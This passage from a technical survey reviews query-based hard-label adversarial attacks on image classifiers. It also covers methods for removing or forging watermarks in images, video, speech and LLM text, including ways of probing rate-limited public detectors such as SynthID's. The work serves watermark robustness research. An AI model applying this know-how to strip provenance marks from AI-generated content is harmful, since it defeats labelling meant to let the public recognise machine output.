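*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) argues that estimating the shape of the boundary is wasteful early in a targeted attack, while the image is still far from the original. The paper's attack, TEA, starts from an image of the target class, makes large changes first and leaves boundary estimation for later.

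TEA keeps the edges of the target-class image, because classifiers rely heavily on edges and shapes, and changes the smooth areas between them:

1. Find the edges with a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, and blur the result into a mask $M$ with values near 1 at the edges and near 0 elsewhere.
2. Move the whole image towards the original, but move each pixel in proportion to $1-M$. Increase the step by 10% after every success, and stop when the classifier no longer returns the target class.
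3. Choose a random patch where the image still differs greatly from the original, and move that patch in the same way. Make the change fade out towards the patch's border so that it doesn't create a new edge. Keep it if the classifier still returns the target class.
4. After 25 failures in a row, switch to CGBA-H, the attack by Reza and colleagues that searches along the boundary.

In one example, where the goal was to make the network classify a picture of a bee-eater as a spoonbill, step 2 reduced the distance by about 20% in 15 queries. The attack switched to CGBA-H after an average of 550 to 600 queries, depending on the network.

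Swaminathan and Akgün compared TEA followed by CGBA-H with CGBA-H alone on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images. Both attacks had the same total number of queries and the same final search, so this is a fair test of the start. The median ℓ2 sizes were:

| Queries | ResNet-50, CGBA-H alone | ResNet-50, TEA first | ViT, CGBA-H alone | ViT, TEA first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 38.5 |
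| 2,500 | 39.7 | 29.7 | 32.6 | 28.1 |
| 5,000 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 20,000 | 4.19 | 4.01 | 4.64 | 4.96 |

On the ResNet-50, TEA reduced the perturbation by 30% at 1,000 queries but by only 4% at 20,000. By interpolation between the reported budgets, CGBA-H alone needs about 1,300 to 1,400 more queries to match each of TEA's results at 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 queries. TEA therefore saves a roughly constant number of queries, which matters less as the run gets longer.

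On the ViT, the head start was about 900 queries at first and had disappeared by 5,000. By 20,000 queries, the attack that began with TEA had a 7% larger perturbation. At the same point, TEA was 4% ahead on one of the other two networks and 1% behind on the second. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, since both TEA and CGBA-H make random choices.

### Varied starting directions

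Searching over sign patterns makes a targeted attack harder to start. The attacker has an image of the target class, but can only use the sign of its difference from the original at each pixel value. Moving every value by the same amount in these directions doesn't reproduce that image, and the result may not be classified as the target class at any distance. Yuan and colleagues found that a pattern made from a target-class image reached the class at some distance in 39% of cases on CIFAR-10, 12% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet. Patterns made from images of other classes succeeded less often.

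Trying more patterns only helps if they differ. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues made sets of 200 patterns by altering target-class images or swapping in others of the same class. In the least varied sets, 38% of the patterns worked on average, but only 73% of the sets contained any that worked. Practically every set would have contained one if the patterns had succeeded independently, but they were so similar that they tended to fail together. In the most varied sets, a similar share of patterns worked (40%), but 98% of the sets contained at least one that did.

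The GuidedRay attack therefore makes altered copies of a target-class image by randomly adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It turns each copy into a sign pattern and tests the pattern with one query, at the same ℓ2 distance as the copy. It tries copies until the classifier returns the target class, then continues from that pattern with RayS's search.

The reported success rates of this one-query test are puzzling. Yuan and colleagues say it accepted 47% of patterns made from ImageNet target-class images, but when they checked 200 distances along each such pattern, only 10% reached the target class at any of them. They clipped pixel values to the valid range in the second experiment and may not have done so in the first, which could explain the difference.

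On 1,000 images from each dataset, the targeted success rates with one target-class image were:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Queries | RayS | HopSkipJump | Bounce | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 500 | 5.2% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 5,000 | 38.9% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 500 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 5,000 | 3.0% | 16.6% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
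| ImageNet, 0.2 | 500 | 0% | 15.0% | 12.8% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | 5,000 | 0% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 40.2% |

Bounce, a 2024 attack, estimates the slope of the boundary from random test images, as HopSkipJump does. The ImageNet limit of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 grey levels, which would be plainly visible in most pictures. The 40.2% success rate therefore does not show that an attacker can make inconspicuous targeted changes with 5,000 queries.

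GuidedRay and RayS use the same search, so the gap in success rate between them is due to the start. At 5,000 queries, the gap is 42 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on CIFAR-100. When Yuan and colleagues kept GuidedRay's start but replaced RayS's search with random block flips, the success rate fell by only 11.5 and 7.2 points. The start thus contributed more than the search, although RayS is easy to beat here because its all-ones start uses no information about the target class. On CIFAR-100, they also ran RayS with a single pattern made from the target-class image, which was only slightly better than ordinary RayS, so most of the gain came from trying many varied patterns.

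GuidedRay's advantage was much smaller in untargeted attacks, where a working direction is easy to find because almost any direction eventually leaves the original class. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of images after 5,000 queries and RayS on 93.4%.

### Help from a surrogate model

A perturbation that fools a surrogate model may give a good starting direction, and the surrogate's gradient can also guide the later search. SQBA (2024) combines surrogate gradients with HopSkipJump's gradient estimates, and Prior-OPT (2025) adds surrogate gradients to Sign-OPT's search over directions.

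*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in its attack, PARS-OPT. The attacker finds the point where the current direction crosses the surrogate's boundary and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin there. This gives a promising change of direction, $p$. The attacker then turns slightly towards $p$, measures how much the distance to the target's boundary changes, and weights $p$ in proportion to that change. Random changes of direction supply the rest of the estimate.

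Even a mediocre surrogate can save many queries. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a Sign-OPT gradient estimate from 200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of 0.03 with the true gradient. Matching a surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.1 would take about 2,400 random directions.

If the surrogate is a poor match for the target, $p$ is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. The measured change is then close to zero, so $p$ gets almost no weight, and the attacker wastes only the queries used to measure it. A bad starting direction from a surrogate wastes more queries, because the search has to undo it. Liu and colleagues say, without testing it themselves, that attacks relying on surrogates do much worse when the two models have different architectures, such as a convolutional network and a transformer, and that using several surrogates reduces the problem.

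A related test of DPAttack put all the noise into the one frequency to which a ResNet-50 was most sensitive, instead of using the image's own frequencies. Against that same ResNet-50, the success rate rose by 8.5 points at 50 queries and 5 points at 500. Against a ViT it fell by 21 points, so in this test, relying entirely on information about the wrong model was worse than using no information about any model.

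### Accelerated ray search

Xu and colleagues also changed how the search uses its gradient estimates. Opt and Sign-OPT start again with a new estimate after every move. ARS-OPT, the version without a surrogate, adds momentum, which carries information from earlier steps forward. It keeps two directions, the current one $\theta_t$ and a second one $m_t$ that accumulates past steps, and estimates the slope at a point between them:

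$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_t + \alpha_t\, m_t.$$

It then updates both directions from this estimate:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \tilde\theta_t - \frac{1}{\hat L}\, g_1, \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t - \frac{\zeta_t}{\alpha_t}\, g_2.$$

Here $\alpha_t$, $\zeta_t$ and $\hat L$ control the step lengths. The estimates $g_1$ and $g_2$ point the same way but have different lengths. With few random directions, $g_1$ captures only a small part of the true slope. ARS-OPT multiplies it by

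$$\frac{d}{\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1}$$

to get $g_2$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $q$ the number of random directions. This makes $g_2$ correct on average. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 200 directions, the factor is about 1,180. It magnifies the random error as well, so $g_2$ goes into the accumulated direction, where errors from different steps can partly cancel.

Xu and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the current distance and the smallest possible distance shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ after $T$ iterations, so ten times as many iterations reduce the bound a hundredfold. But the guarantee can't hold for a boundary where the distance has several separate local minima. The theorem therefore supports the claim that ARS-OPT descends faster, but not that it escapes from a bad starting point.

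Xu and colleagues report that their attacks needed fewer queries than 13 earlier ones in tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They also report that PARS-OPT converged much faster than Prior-OPT. Both obtain $g_1$ in the same way, so that part of the gain comes from the search.

### Variation between runs and between papers

Some of the differences between attacks are no larger than the differences between runs of the same attack. In Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 tests, HopSkipJump succeeded on 20.0% of images with 300 queries, 16.5% with 400 and 20.5% with 500. The success rate could not have fallen if they had continued one set of runs, so they must have started new runs or used different images for each budget. The 3.5-point drop is more than twice the 1.5 points that DPAttack's start gained with ADBA's search. DPAttack's lead over ADBA at 500 queries, 92.0% against 87.5%, is within the margin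 of error for two separate samples of 200 images, but its 32.5-point lead at 50 queries is far outside that margin.

A more serious problem is that HopSkipJump does much worse in these papers than in the paper that introduced it. In untargeted attacks on a 50-layer ResNet, Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of their perturbations were well under 0.05. Liu and colleagues report that only 21% were under 0.05 after the same number of queries. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, Swaminathan and Akgün report a median ℓ2 size of 79.6 for HopSkipJump after 20,000 queries, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 10.95 and Reza and colleagues 7.99. On another network that Swaminathan and Akgün tested, the median stayed at exactly 85.219 from 5,000 to 20,000 queries, which suggests that the attack had stopped working.

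By contrast, their figures for CGBA-H are close to those of Reza and colleagues (4.19 and 4.03 after 20,000 queries), so the comparisons with CGBA-H are much more informative than those with HopSkipJump.

### Whether the start still matters at large budgets

For untargeted attacks, the advantage of a better start mostly disappears as the query budget grows, though this takes more queries on a difficult classifier. Liu and colleagues attacked a large CLIP model, which classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. DPAttack's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than ADBA's at 500 queries (67.5% against 49.5%), 4.5 points higher at 6,000 and half a point higher at 30,000. These success rates don't show whether the final perturbation would be smaller.

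In GuidedRay's targeted attacks, extra starting images helped more as the query budget grew. With 30 target-class images instead of one, the success rate on ImageNet rose from 17.1% to 36.2% at 500 queries, and from 40.2% to 77.4% at 5,000. Nearly all the failures at 5,000 queries probably occurred because the attack never found a working direction, and so had nothing to improve with its remaining queries. With one target-class image, GuidedRay found a working direction for only 42.0% of the ImageNet images even with 10,000 queries, barely more than the 40.2% on which the whole attack succeeded with 5,000. With 10 target-class images, it found a working direction for 75.1% and the whole attack succeeded on 71.4%.

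This difficulty comes partly from the decision to use only sign patterns. HopSkipJump and CGBA-H can always begin, because they start from the target-class image, which already has the wanted label. For attacks of this kind, the TEA results are the best available evidence, and they show a large effect at 1,000 queries and almost none at 20,000. Neither attack had converged by that point. On the ResNet-50, the median perturbation with TEA fell from 5.43 to 4.01 over the last 5,000 queries.

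## 2025 and 2026: newer watermarks tested with yes-or-no access

Neural watermarks newer than HiDDeN and UDH are trained to survive much heavier compression and noise. Researchers have tested several on images, video and speech against an attacker who sees only the detector's decision. As with WEvade-B-Q, the important result is the size of the perturbation.

### Broken Arrows against two neural watermarks

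Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken Arrows, the watermark from the second BOWS contest, with two neural watermarks, TrustMark (100 bits) and Video Seal (256 bits). They used 200 photographs of 1024 × 1024 pixels and scaled every watermark to a PSNR of 42 dB, a typical change of 2 grey levels, so that none would be more robust just because it was stronger.

They also gave all three the same type of detector. TrustMark and Video Seal normally round the decoder's outputs to 0s and 1s. Gesny and Giboulot skipped the rounding and measured the angle between the raw outputs and the true message, written as +1s and −1s. The detector flags an image if this angle is small enough, as in Broken Arrows. For $M$ random outputs, the chance of an angle of at most $\theta$ is

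$$P_{FA} = 1 - I_{\cos^2\theta}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{M-1}{2}\right),$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. They allowed one false alarm per million unmarked images, as the contest had, and an attack succeeds if the detector no longer flags the image at that level. By this formula the cosine has to reach about 0.30 for Video Seal and 0.46 for TrustMark. If all the outputs were equally strong, an attacker would have to corrupt about 90 of Video Seal's 256 bits, or 27 of TrustMark's 100.

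The attack was CGBA, which searches along a semicircle for a closer boundary point. It had a budget of 2,000 queries per image. Each iteration used about 10 queries for the search and only 2 for the gradient estimate, so the budget allowed roughly 165 iterations.

To succeed on every image, the attack needed a perturbation nearly 15 dB larger for Broken Arrows than for the neural watermarks, or more than 5 times as large. Gesny and Giboulot give the individual curves as graphs, but their white-box results limit the possible values. An attacker who holds the Broken Arrows key can calculate the smallest perturbation exactly, and succeeded on every image only at about 40 dB (higher figures mean smaller perturbations). This is a typical change of 2.6 grey levels, slightly more than the watermark itself. An attacker with yes-or-no answers can't succeed with a smaller perturbation, so the corresponding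 figure for the neural watermarks is at most about 55 dB. With full access to the neural detectors, the attack needed only about 60 dB, or a quarter of a grey level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store.

### Where the gap comes from

Gesny and Giboulot attribute the weakness of the neural detectors to blind spots. A network learns from a finite set of images, so its detection region contains gaps close to almost any watermarked image. After 10 queries, the attacked image was already closer to the original for Video Seal than for Broken Arrows. In an earlier theoretical study, they predicted that an attack progresses slowly after a poor first boundary point, so the starting point may explain part of the difference at 2,000 queries.

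The result surprised them, because CGBA should do well against a detector as close to linear as Broken Arrows. They may have handicapped it by limiting the search to the lowest 1.25% of the image's frequencies, since Broken Arrows hides its signal in the middle bands of a wavelet transform, mostly above that range. The white-box results suggest that this limit did not create the gap, which was wider with full access (about 20 dB) than with yes-or-no answers (15 dB). CGBA therefore came somewhat closer to the best possible result on Broken Arrows than on the neural watermarks.

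They also argue that neural watermarks lack a secret key. Broken Arrows keeps its directions secret, so its owner can publish the program without the key. A neural detector is the same network for everyone, so once it is public, anyone can compute its gradient and trivially remove the watermark or copy it to other images. The argument is sound for published detectors, but neither test measures how much protection the key adds, because the attacker had both the key and the network in the white-box test and neither in the black-box test.

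The comparison leaves out cropping, rotation and other geometric changes, which neural watermarks usually handle well. Gesny and Giboulot also point out that designers optimise neural watermarks to carry long messages, which is harder than yes-or-no detection.

### Recovering a secret boundary from queries

A secret key protects a watermark only if the detector's answers don't reveal the key. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) examines this for watermarks built into diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. One such watermark, PRC, stores its code in the signs of the noise values. An attacker who knows this can flip the signs of the values nearest zero by changing those values very little.

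If the noise is normally distributed with a typical size of 1, flipping the signs of the quarter of its values nearest zero takes a typical change of 0.09 per value. Adding random noise until a quarter of the signs flip takes a typical change of 1, about 11 times as much.

A proposed defence mixes the noise values with a secret matrix before reading the signs, so the attacker no longer knows which signs are easy to flip. The paper's attack on this defence first adds filtered random noise with a strength proportional to $\tan(\pi\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the share of flipped signs that the detector tolerates. For normally distributed values, noise of this relative strength flips exactly that share, which puts the image near the boundary. The attack then uses independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to recover the directions that make up the boundary. With a good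 enough estimate of the matrix, the attacker can again flip the signs that are easy to flip.

An attacker who recovers the matrix can reuse it on other images that share it, as with the secret pattern in the 1998 sensitivity attack.

### The Triangle Attack on video

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VideoMarkBench*, tested video watermarks with the Triangle Attack, which Xiaosen Wang and colleagues had published for images in 2022. It estimates no gradient. At each step it forms a triangle from the original, the current successful image and a new candidate. If the current image is at distance $\delta$, the attacker turns by an angle $\beta$ at the original and chooses an angle $\alpha$ at the candidate, the candidate's distance is

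$$\delta' = \delta\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha}.$$

This is shorter than $\delta$ whenever $\beta + 2\alpha$ exceeds 180°. From a distance of 10, a turn of 30° with $\alpha$ = 90° gives a candidate at a distance of 8.7, on the semicircle that CGBA searches. With $\alpha$ = 110°, the candidate is at 6.8 but is more likely to fail. The attack raises $\alpha$ after a success and lowers it after a failure.

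To apply this to video, Jiang and colleagues stack all the frames into one large image and search for a single perturbation of it. For a clip of 14 frames at 576 × 1024 pixels, this image has about 25 million values. They attacked StegaStamp, which marks each frame separately with 32 bits, and Video Seal and REVMark, which use 96 bits each. By default, the detector averages the bitwise accuracy over the frames.

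For removal, Jiang and colleagues start by adding Gaussian noise to the video until the detector no longer detects the watermark. They say only that the query budget is the attack's default. The perturbation shrank most in the first 100 queries and slowly after that. Removing Video Seal took much smaller perturbations than removing the other two, which they attribute mainly to the starting point, because moderate noise is enough to defeat Video Seal.

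The starting point matters even more because the Triangle Attack reduces the ℓ2 distance, while the reported sizes are in ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. This measure exaggerates Gaussian noise. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 defeats the watermark in almost every Video Seal video. Its typical change is 38 grey levels, but the largest change among 25 million values would be about 0.8 of the full range before clipping. The reported sizes are therefore weak evidence of how visible the changes are.

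The ranking of videos by robustness also depended on the attack. Clips from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, were more robust than others to Triangle Attack but more vulnerable to Square Attack, which uses the detector's score.

### Forging a watermark

In a forgery attack, the attacker instead wants the detector to flag a genuine video as watermarked. The search must start from a video that already carries the watermark, and Jiang and colleagues used an unrelated, randomly chosen one. With StegaStamp and Video Seal, the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stayed at the maximum of 1, so the attack made no useful progress. With REVMark, it fell only to 0.6, which still ruins the video.

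They then started from a watermarked version of the target video and found that the result depended heavily on the starting point. This is among the clearest evidence that the starting point matters, although the second start is unrealistic because anyone who can watermark the target video has already forged the watermark.

Forgery is harder than removal because far fewer videos lie on the side of the boundary the attacker wants to reach. If a detector flags 1 in 10,000 unmarked videos, a removal attacker can aim for almost any video, while a forger has to find one of the few that the detector flags.

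The rule for combining frames can shift this balance. One option is to flag a video if at least $k$ frames look watermarked. With StegaStamp, a frame counts as watermarked if at least 27 of its 32 bits match, which happens by chance about 6 times in 100,000. If the frames were independent, $k$ = 2 would be enough to keep the false-alarm rate for a 14-frame video below 1 in 10,000. An attacker would then have to remove the watermark from 13 of the 14 frames to avoid detection, but forge it in only two to trigger a false detection. This rule was the most robust against removal in the white-box and score-based tests, and it was also the weakest against forgery in the white-box tests.

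### HopSkipJump on speech

Audio tests began slightly earlier. For each watermark, *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) ran HopSkipJump on 200 five-second speech clips from each of two datasets. Each attack started from the quietest Gaussian noise that evaded the detector and continued for 10,000 iterations. Some runs changed the sound wave directly, and others changed its spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time.

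They measured the result by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), where 20 dB means that the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, and by ViSQOL, a model of perceived quality from 1 to 5. They consider 3 or more good. In the sound wave, more iterations brought no improvement. In the spectrogram, the attack began with worse quality but ended with much better results for three of the four detectors:

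| Detector | SNR after 10,000 iterations | ViSQOL |
|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 40 dB | 4.5 |
| Timbre | about 30 dB | about 4 |
| AudioSeal, comparing bits | about 30 dB | about 4 |
| AudioSeal, using its detection probability | below 10 dB | below 3 |

The two AudioSeal rows use the same watermark and decoder network. Only the decision rule differs, and it changed the perturbation's amplitude by a factor of more than 10. Even so, the result in AudioSeal's last row reflects the limits of the search more than the strength of the watermark. With full access to the network, Liu and colleagues removed every watermark at 20 dB, so much smaller perturbations existed, but HopSkipJump did not find them.

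It is unclear how many queries Liu and colleagues used per clip, but their figure of 10,000 probably counts queries rather than iterations. Each gradient estimate could grow from 100 queries to a maximum of 1,000, so 10,000 full iterations would take about 10 million queries per clip. The removal tests alone involved 3,200 runs. Completing that many runs of this length within the roughly 430 hours of GPU time used for the whole study would require each GPU to produce over 20,000 decisions a second.

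Forgery failed on audio too: the attack had to sacrifice most of the sound quality to make the detector flag an unmarked clip.

*SSTMark* (2026) reports a very different result for AudioSeal. The paper introduces a watermark in the words of generated speech. The system transcribes the speech, replaces some words with synonyms favoured by a secret key, and reads the new text aloud in the same voice. The detector transcribes the recording and checks whether favoured words occur unusually often. Removing this watermark requires changing the words or degrading the recording until transcription fails.

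The test ran HopSkipJump on the sound wave from a noise start, with at most 500 queries. It measured a version of SNR that ignores changes in loudness:

| Queries | SSTMark | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 dB | 48.4 dB |
| 300 | 4.6 dB | 55.5 dB |
| 500 | 4.1 dB | 59.4 dB |

For SSTMark, the perturbation had more than half the amplitude of the speech, which is consistent with the design. For AudioSeal, it was under half a percent of the speech amplitude after 100 queries. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' result and with another test in the same paper, where AudioSeal's detector detected the watermark in every clip with Gaussian noise at 10 dB and in 59% at 5 dB. A search that starts from noise should therefore reach the boundary below 10 dB, and 100 queries are barely enough for HopSkipJump's first gradient estimate. Either the attack started from something other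 than noise or the detector was set differently.

SSTMark's own result is more plausible but incomplete. The quality of the attacked audio fell slightly between 300 and 500 queries, which can't happen if an attacker continues one run and keeps the best result. Five hundred queries are also very few for a recording of about 40 seconds, or 640,000 samples. Even without an attack, the detector missed the watermark in 9% of recordings at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

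### Starts and stopping rules compared

| Study | Start | Stopping rule | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesny and Giboulot (images) | CGBA's first boundary point, after about 10 queries | 2,000 queries | PSNR |
| Jiang and colleagues (video) | Gaussian noise, increased until the detector misses the video | The attack's default budget | Mean ℓ∞ |
| Liu and colleagues (audio) | Quietest Gaussian noise that evades the detector | 10,000 iterations | SNR, ViSQOL |
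| *SSTMark* (audio) | Random or Gaussian noise | 100, 300 or 500 queries | Loudness-adjusted SNR and two quality scores |

Perturbation sizes are not directly comparable between any two of these studies. Video Seal appears in both the image and the video tests, but with 256 bits in one and 96 in the other, and with different attacks, budgets and measures. Comparisons within a study are fairer because every watermark is tested with the same procedure. But starting from noise still favours watermarks trained to withstand noise, and with a small budget this advantage lasts until the attack ends.

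WEvade-B-Q started from a compressed copy in 2023, but none of the four studies reports doing so. Starting that way would help less for images now. Gesny and Giboulot found that JPEG compression defeated the watermarks they tested only at quality 5, and even then mainly TrustMark, so the attack would often have to start from a badly damaged picture.

For audio, starting from a compressed recording looks much more promising. Liu and colleagues found that three codecs (Opus, EnCodec and SoundStream) removed watermarks while keeping ViSQOL scores at 3 or more. In *SSTMark*'s tests, AudioSeal's detector missed the watermark in every recording compressed with Opus at 48 kilobits per second. For AudioSeal's standard detector, ordinary compression may therefore give better sound than HopSkipJump's final result.

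### Removal without a detector

An attacker can also remove a watermark without querying the detector. Regeneration, for example, passes the image through a generative model that redraws it without the watermark. Gesny and Giboulot found that regeneration worked equally well against all three of their watermarks, but that every method without detector feedback had to lower the PSNR to 30 dB or less, a typical change of at least 8 grey levels. PSNR overstates the visible damage from regeneration, because a redrawn leaf or hair can look natural and still differ in every pixel.

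Adding a second watermark does less damage. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, trained a classifier to recognise which of eight methods had marked an image, and it was right for 88% to 95% of images. They then applied the same method again with a new message, or a method called ZoDiac if the original watermark came from inside the image generator. The table shows the share of images in which the detector still found the first watermark, at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

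| First watermark | Second watermark added | One regeneration | Four regenerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 26% | 11% |
| StegaStamp | 22% | 98% | 90% |
| Tree-Ring | 28% | 96% | 93% |
| ZoDiac | 46% | 98% | 86% |
| WAM | 86% | 35% | 27% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Bulychev and colleagues limited regeneration to about the same loss of quality as their own attack, although four rounds of regeneration still degraded the image more. For StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal, they report that a second watermark causes less than half the visual damage of the strongest regeneration attacks. Adding one requires only an existing watermarking program. But the image still carries a watermark, now with the attacker's message in it, so the attack suits someone who wants to claim the picture better than someone who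 wants to pass it off as a photograph.

Other methods need access to the image generator. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When There Is No Decoder*, retrained a generator with a surrogate decoder so that it stopped embedding the original message. Their best attack lowered the share of correct bits to 48%, about chance level. They prefer such methods to HopSkipJump because frequent queries can expose the attacker. For audio, *SweepMark* (2026) describes a query-free attack that adds two complementary sound patterns and adjusts their strength to the recording.

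None of these attackers can check whether the watermark is gone. An attacker who added a second watermark to images marked with RoSteALS would fail on 99 out of 100 and not know it. They also can't tell when to stop, so they have to damage every image as much as the most resistant one requires. *ProxyEraseAgent* (2026) tries to get the missing feedback from public decoders. It estimates from the image which of them behaves most like the hidden one, then tries compression, distortion, reconstruction and gradient-based changes until that decoder's response weakens. Like the surrogate attack of 2023, this works only to the extent that the two decoders respond alike.

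A single yes-or-no answer from the real detector shows whether it misses the watermark in an image, and about ten more allow a binary search back towards the original. Reducing the perturbation further takes increasingly many queries. Regeneration also combines easily with a hard-label attack, which can start from any regenerated image that the detector misses.

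## 2026: public watermark detectors and limits on repeated queries

Most of the watermark attacks described so far queried detectors that researchers ran on their own computers. In 2026, anyone with an account could get yes-or-no answers from the detectors of large AI companies. That year, the European Union also began requiring AI companies to mark what their systems generate.

### The duty to mark AI output

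Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that a machine can recognise them as such. The Indian Express reports that the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of annual turnover. More than 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on transparency.

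The duty concerns the content, so it doesn't by itself settle who may use a detector or how much the detector has to reveal. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) adds that Article 50 requires marking methods to be interoperable as far as is technically feasible. Interoperability is difficult while most companies keep their detectors private for fear that attackers would use a detector's answers to remove or forge the watermark.

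Within days of Anthropic announcing a watermark for text from future Claude models, developers published tools that claimed to remove it. As The Indian Express points out, nobody can be certain that these tools work until Anthropic releases its detector, which the company plans to do through an API. The detector will let readers check whether a text came from Claude, but it will also let people who use removal tools check whether the watermark is gone.

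### SynthID Detector

Google has put its SynthID watermark into AI-generated media since 2023. On 7 October 2026 it opened SynthID Detector to everyone. The website had previously served only journalists, researchers and other selected users. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, it recognises images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and will soon add Apple. It doesn't check text.

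Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* and a help page, Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, describe the access that the website and the Gemini app give:

| | SynthID Detector website | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone logged in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account | Signed-in users |
| Possible answers | Detected or not detected | Detected, not detected or unclear |
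| Limit | About 10 checks a day | About 10 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files in any 24 hours |

A Google spokesperson reportedly said that the website's limit is there to stop people from using its answers to find a way to remove the watermark.

Reports differ on whether the SynthID Detector website reveals more than a yes or no. Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの“透かし”をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026) reports that for video and audio it shows which segments carry the watermark, while Engadget writes that it gives no information about parts of a file. The Gemini app shows in which parts of a video it found the watermark. A positive result doesn't distinguish generated media from edited media, since Search Engine Journal quotes the wording as "made or edited with Google AI".

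No published study appears to have run a hard-label attack against any company's public watermark detector, including SynthID Detector. EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, mentions claims that some tools can remove SynthID, but these claims are not measurements. Results for other watermarks don't carry over, because the perturbation needed for removal varied greatly between watermarks even within a single study.

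### How much a public text detector helps an attacker

Milis and colleagues measured what an attacker gains from a public detector for text. They attacked only their own implementations of published watermarks.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each at random from the likely candidates. A watermark replaces this randomness with numbers computed from a secret key and the few tokens before. In the Gumbel-max method, each candidate $v$ gets a number $r(v)$ between 0 and 1, and the model picks the candidate with the highest $r(v)^{1/p(v)}$, where $p(v)$ is its probability. Averaged over all keys, every candidate keeps its original probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of $r$. The detector recomputes these values and adds up

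$$S = \sum_t -\ln(1 - r_t).$$

Without a watermark, each term averages 1, so an unmarked text of 360 tokens, the average length in the study, scores about 360. Only one in 1,000 such texts would score above about 421. Milis and colleagues set their thresholds at this false-alarm rate.

They distinguish four levels of access:

- The attacker has no detector and changes the text blindly.
- The detector answers yes or no.
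- The detector returns a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high.
- The detector returns the score of every token.

The p-value is nearly as useful to an attacker as the token scores, because the attacker can submit a text with and without a certain token and compare the two p-values to estimate that token's contribution.

The yes-or-no attacks on text start with the original and move away from it until the detector's decision changes, whereas the image attacks start with an altered image and work back. The text attacks therefore use the detector's answer only as a stopping rule. In one attack, a second language model rephrases the text more and more freely, and the attacker keeps the first version that the detector misses. In the other, the attacker replaces randomly chosen words one at a time and queries the detector after each replacement.

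The study used 1,000 texts for each goal and four watermarks, namely Gumbel-max and a second method called Maryland, each with one or two keys. The success rates ranged as follows:

| Goal | Method | No access | Yes or no | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal | Replacing up to 10% of the text | 1.5–34% | 1.6–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery | Rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
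| Forgery | Replacing up to 10% of the text | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1.3–56% |

For Gumbel-max with two keys, yes-or-no access raised the success rate of rephrasing from 82.0% to 92.9%. It also reduced the change to the text. Milis and colleagues measure this change with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts, and convert it to a scale on which identical texts score 0. The average change fell from 0.054 to 0.046 for rephrasing and from 0.019 to 0.016 for word replacement, about 15% in both cases.

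The attacker with a detector succeeds more often partly because they can try up to five versions and keep one that works. The attacker without one makes a single version and can't tell whether it worked. Still, rephrasing removed most of the watermarks without a detector, so keeping the detector private gives only modest protection against removal.

Forgery success stayed close to chance because an unmarked text usually starts far below the threshold, and the detector returns "no" until the text crosses it. Each new version has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a false alarm, so five versions would succeed about 0.5% of the time. An attacker who kept generating texts until one triggered a false alarm would need about 1,000 queries on average, and more if the false-alarm rate were lower.

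These figures may understate what an attacker can do with yes-or-no access. The early sensitivity attacks on image watermarks also relied only on yes-or-no answers, but they queried the detector with images near its threshold to find which changes affected the answer. Milis and colleagues didn't test that kind of attack on text.

### Publishing half of the watermark

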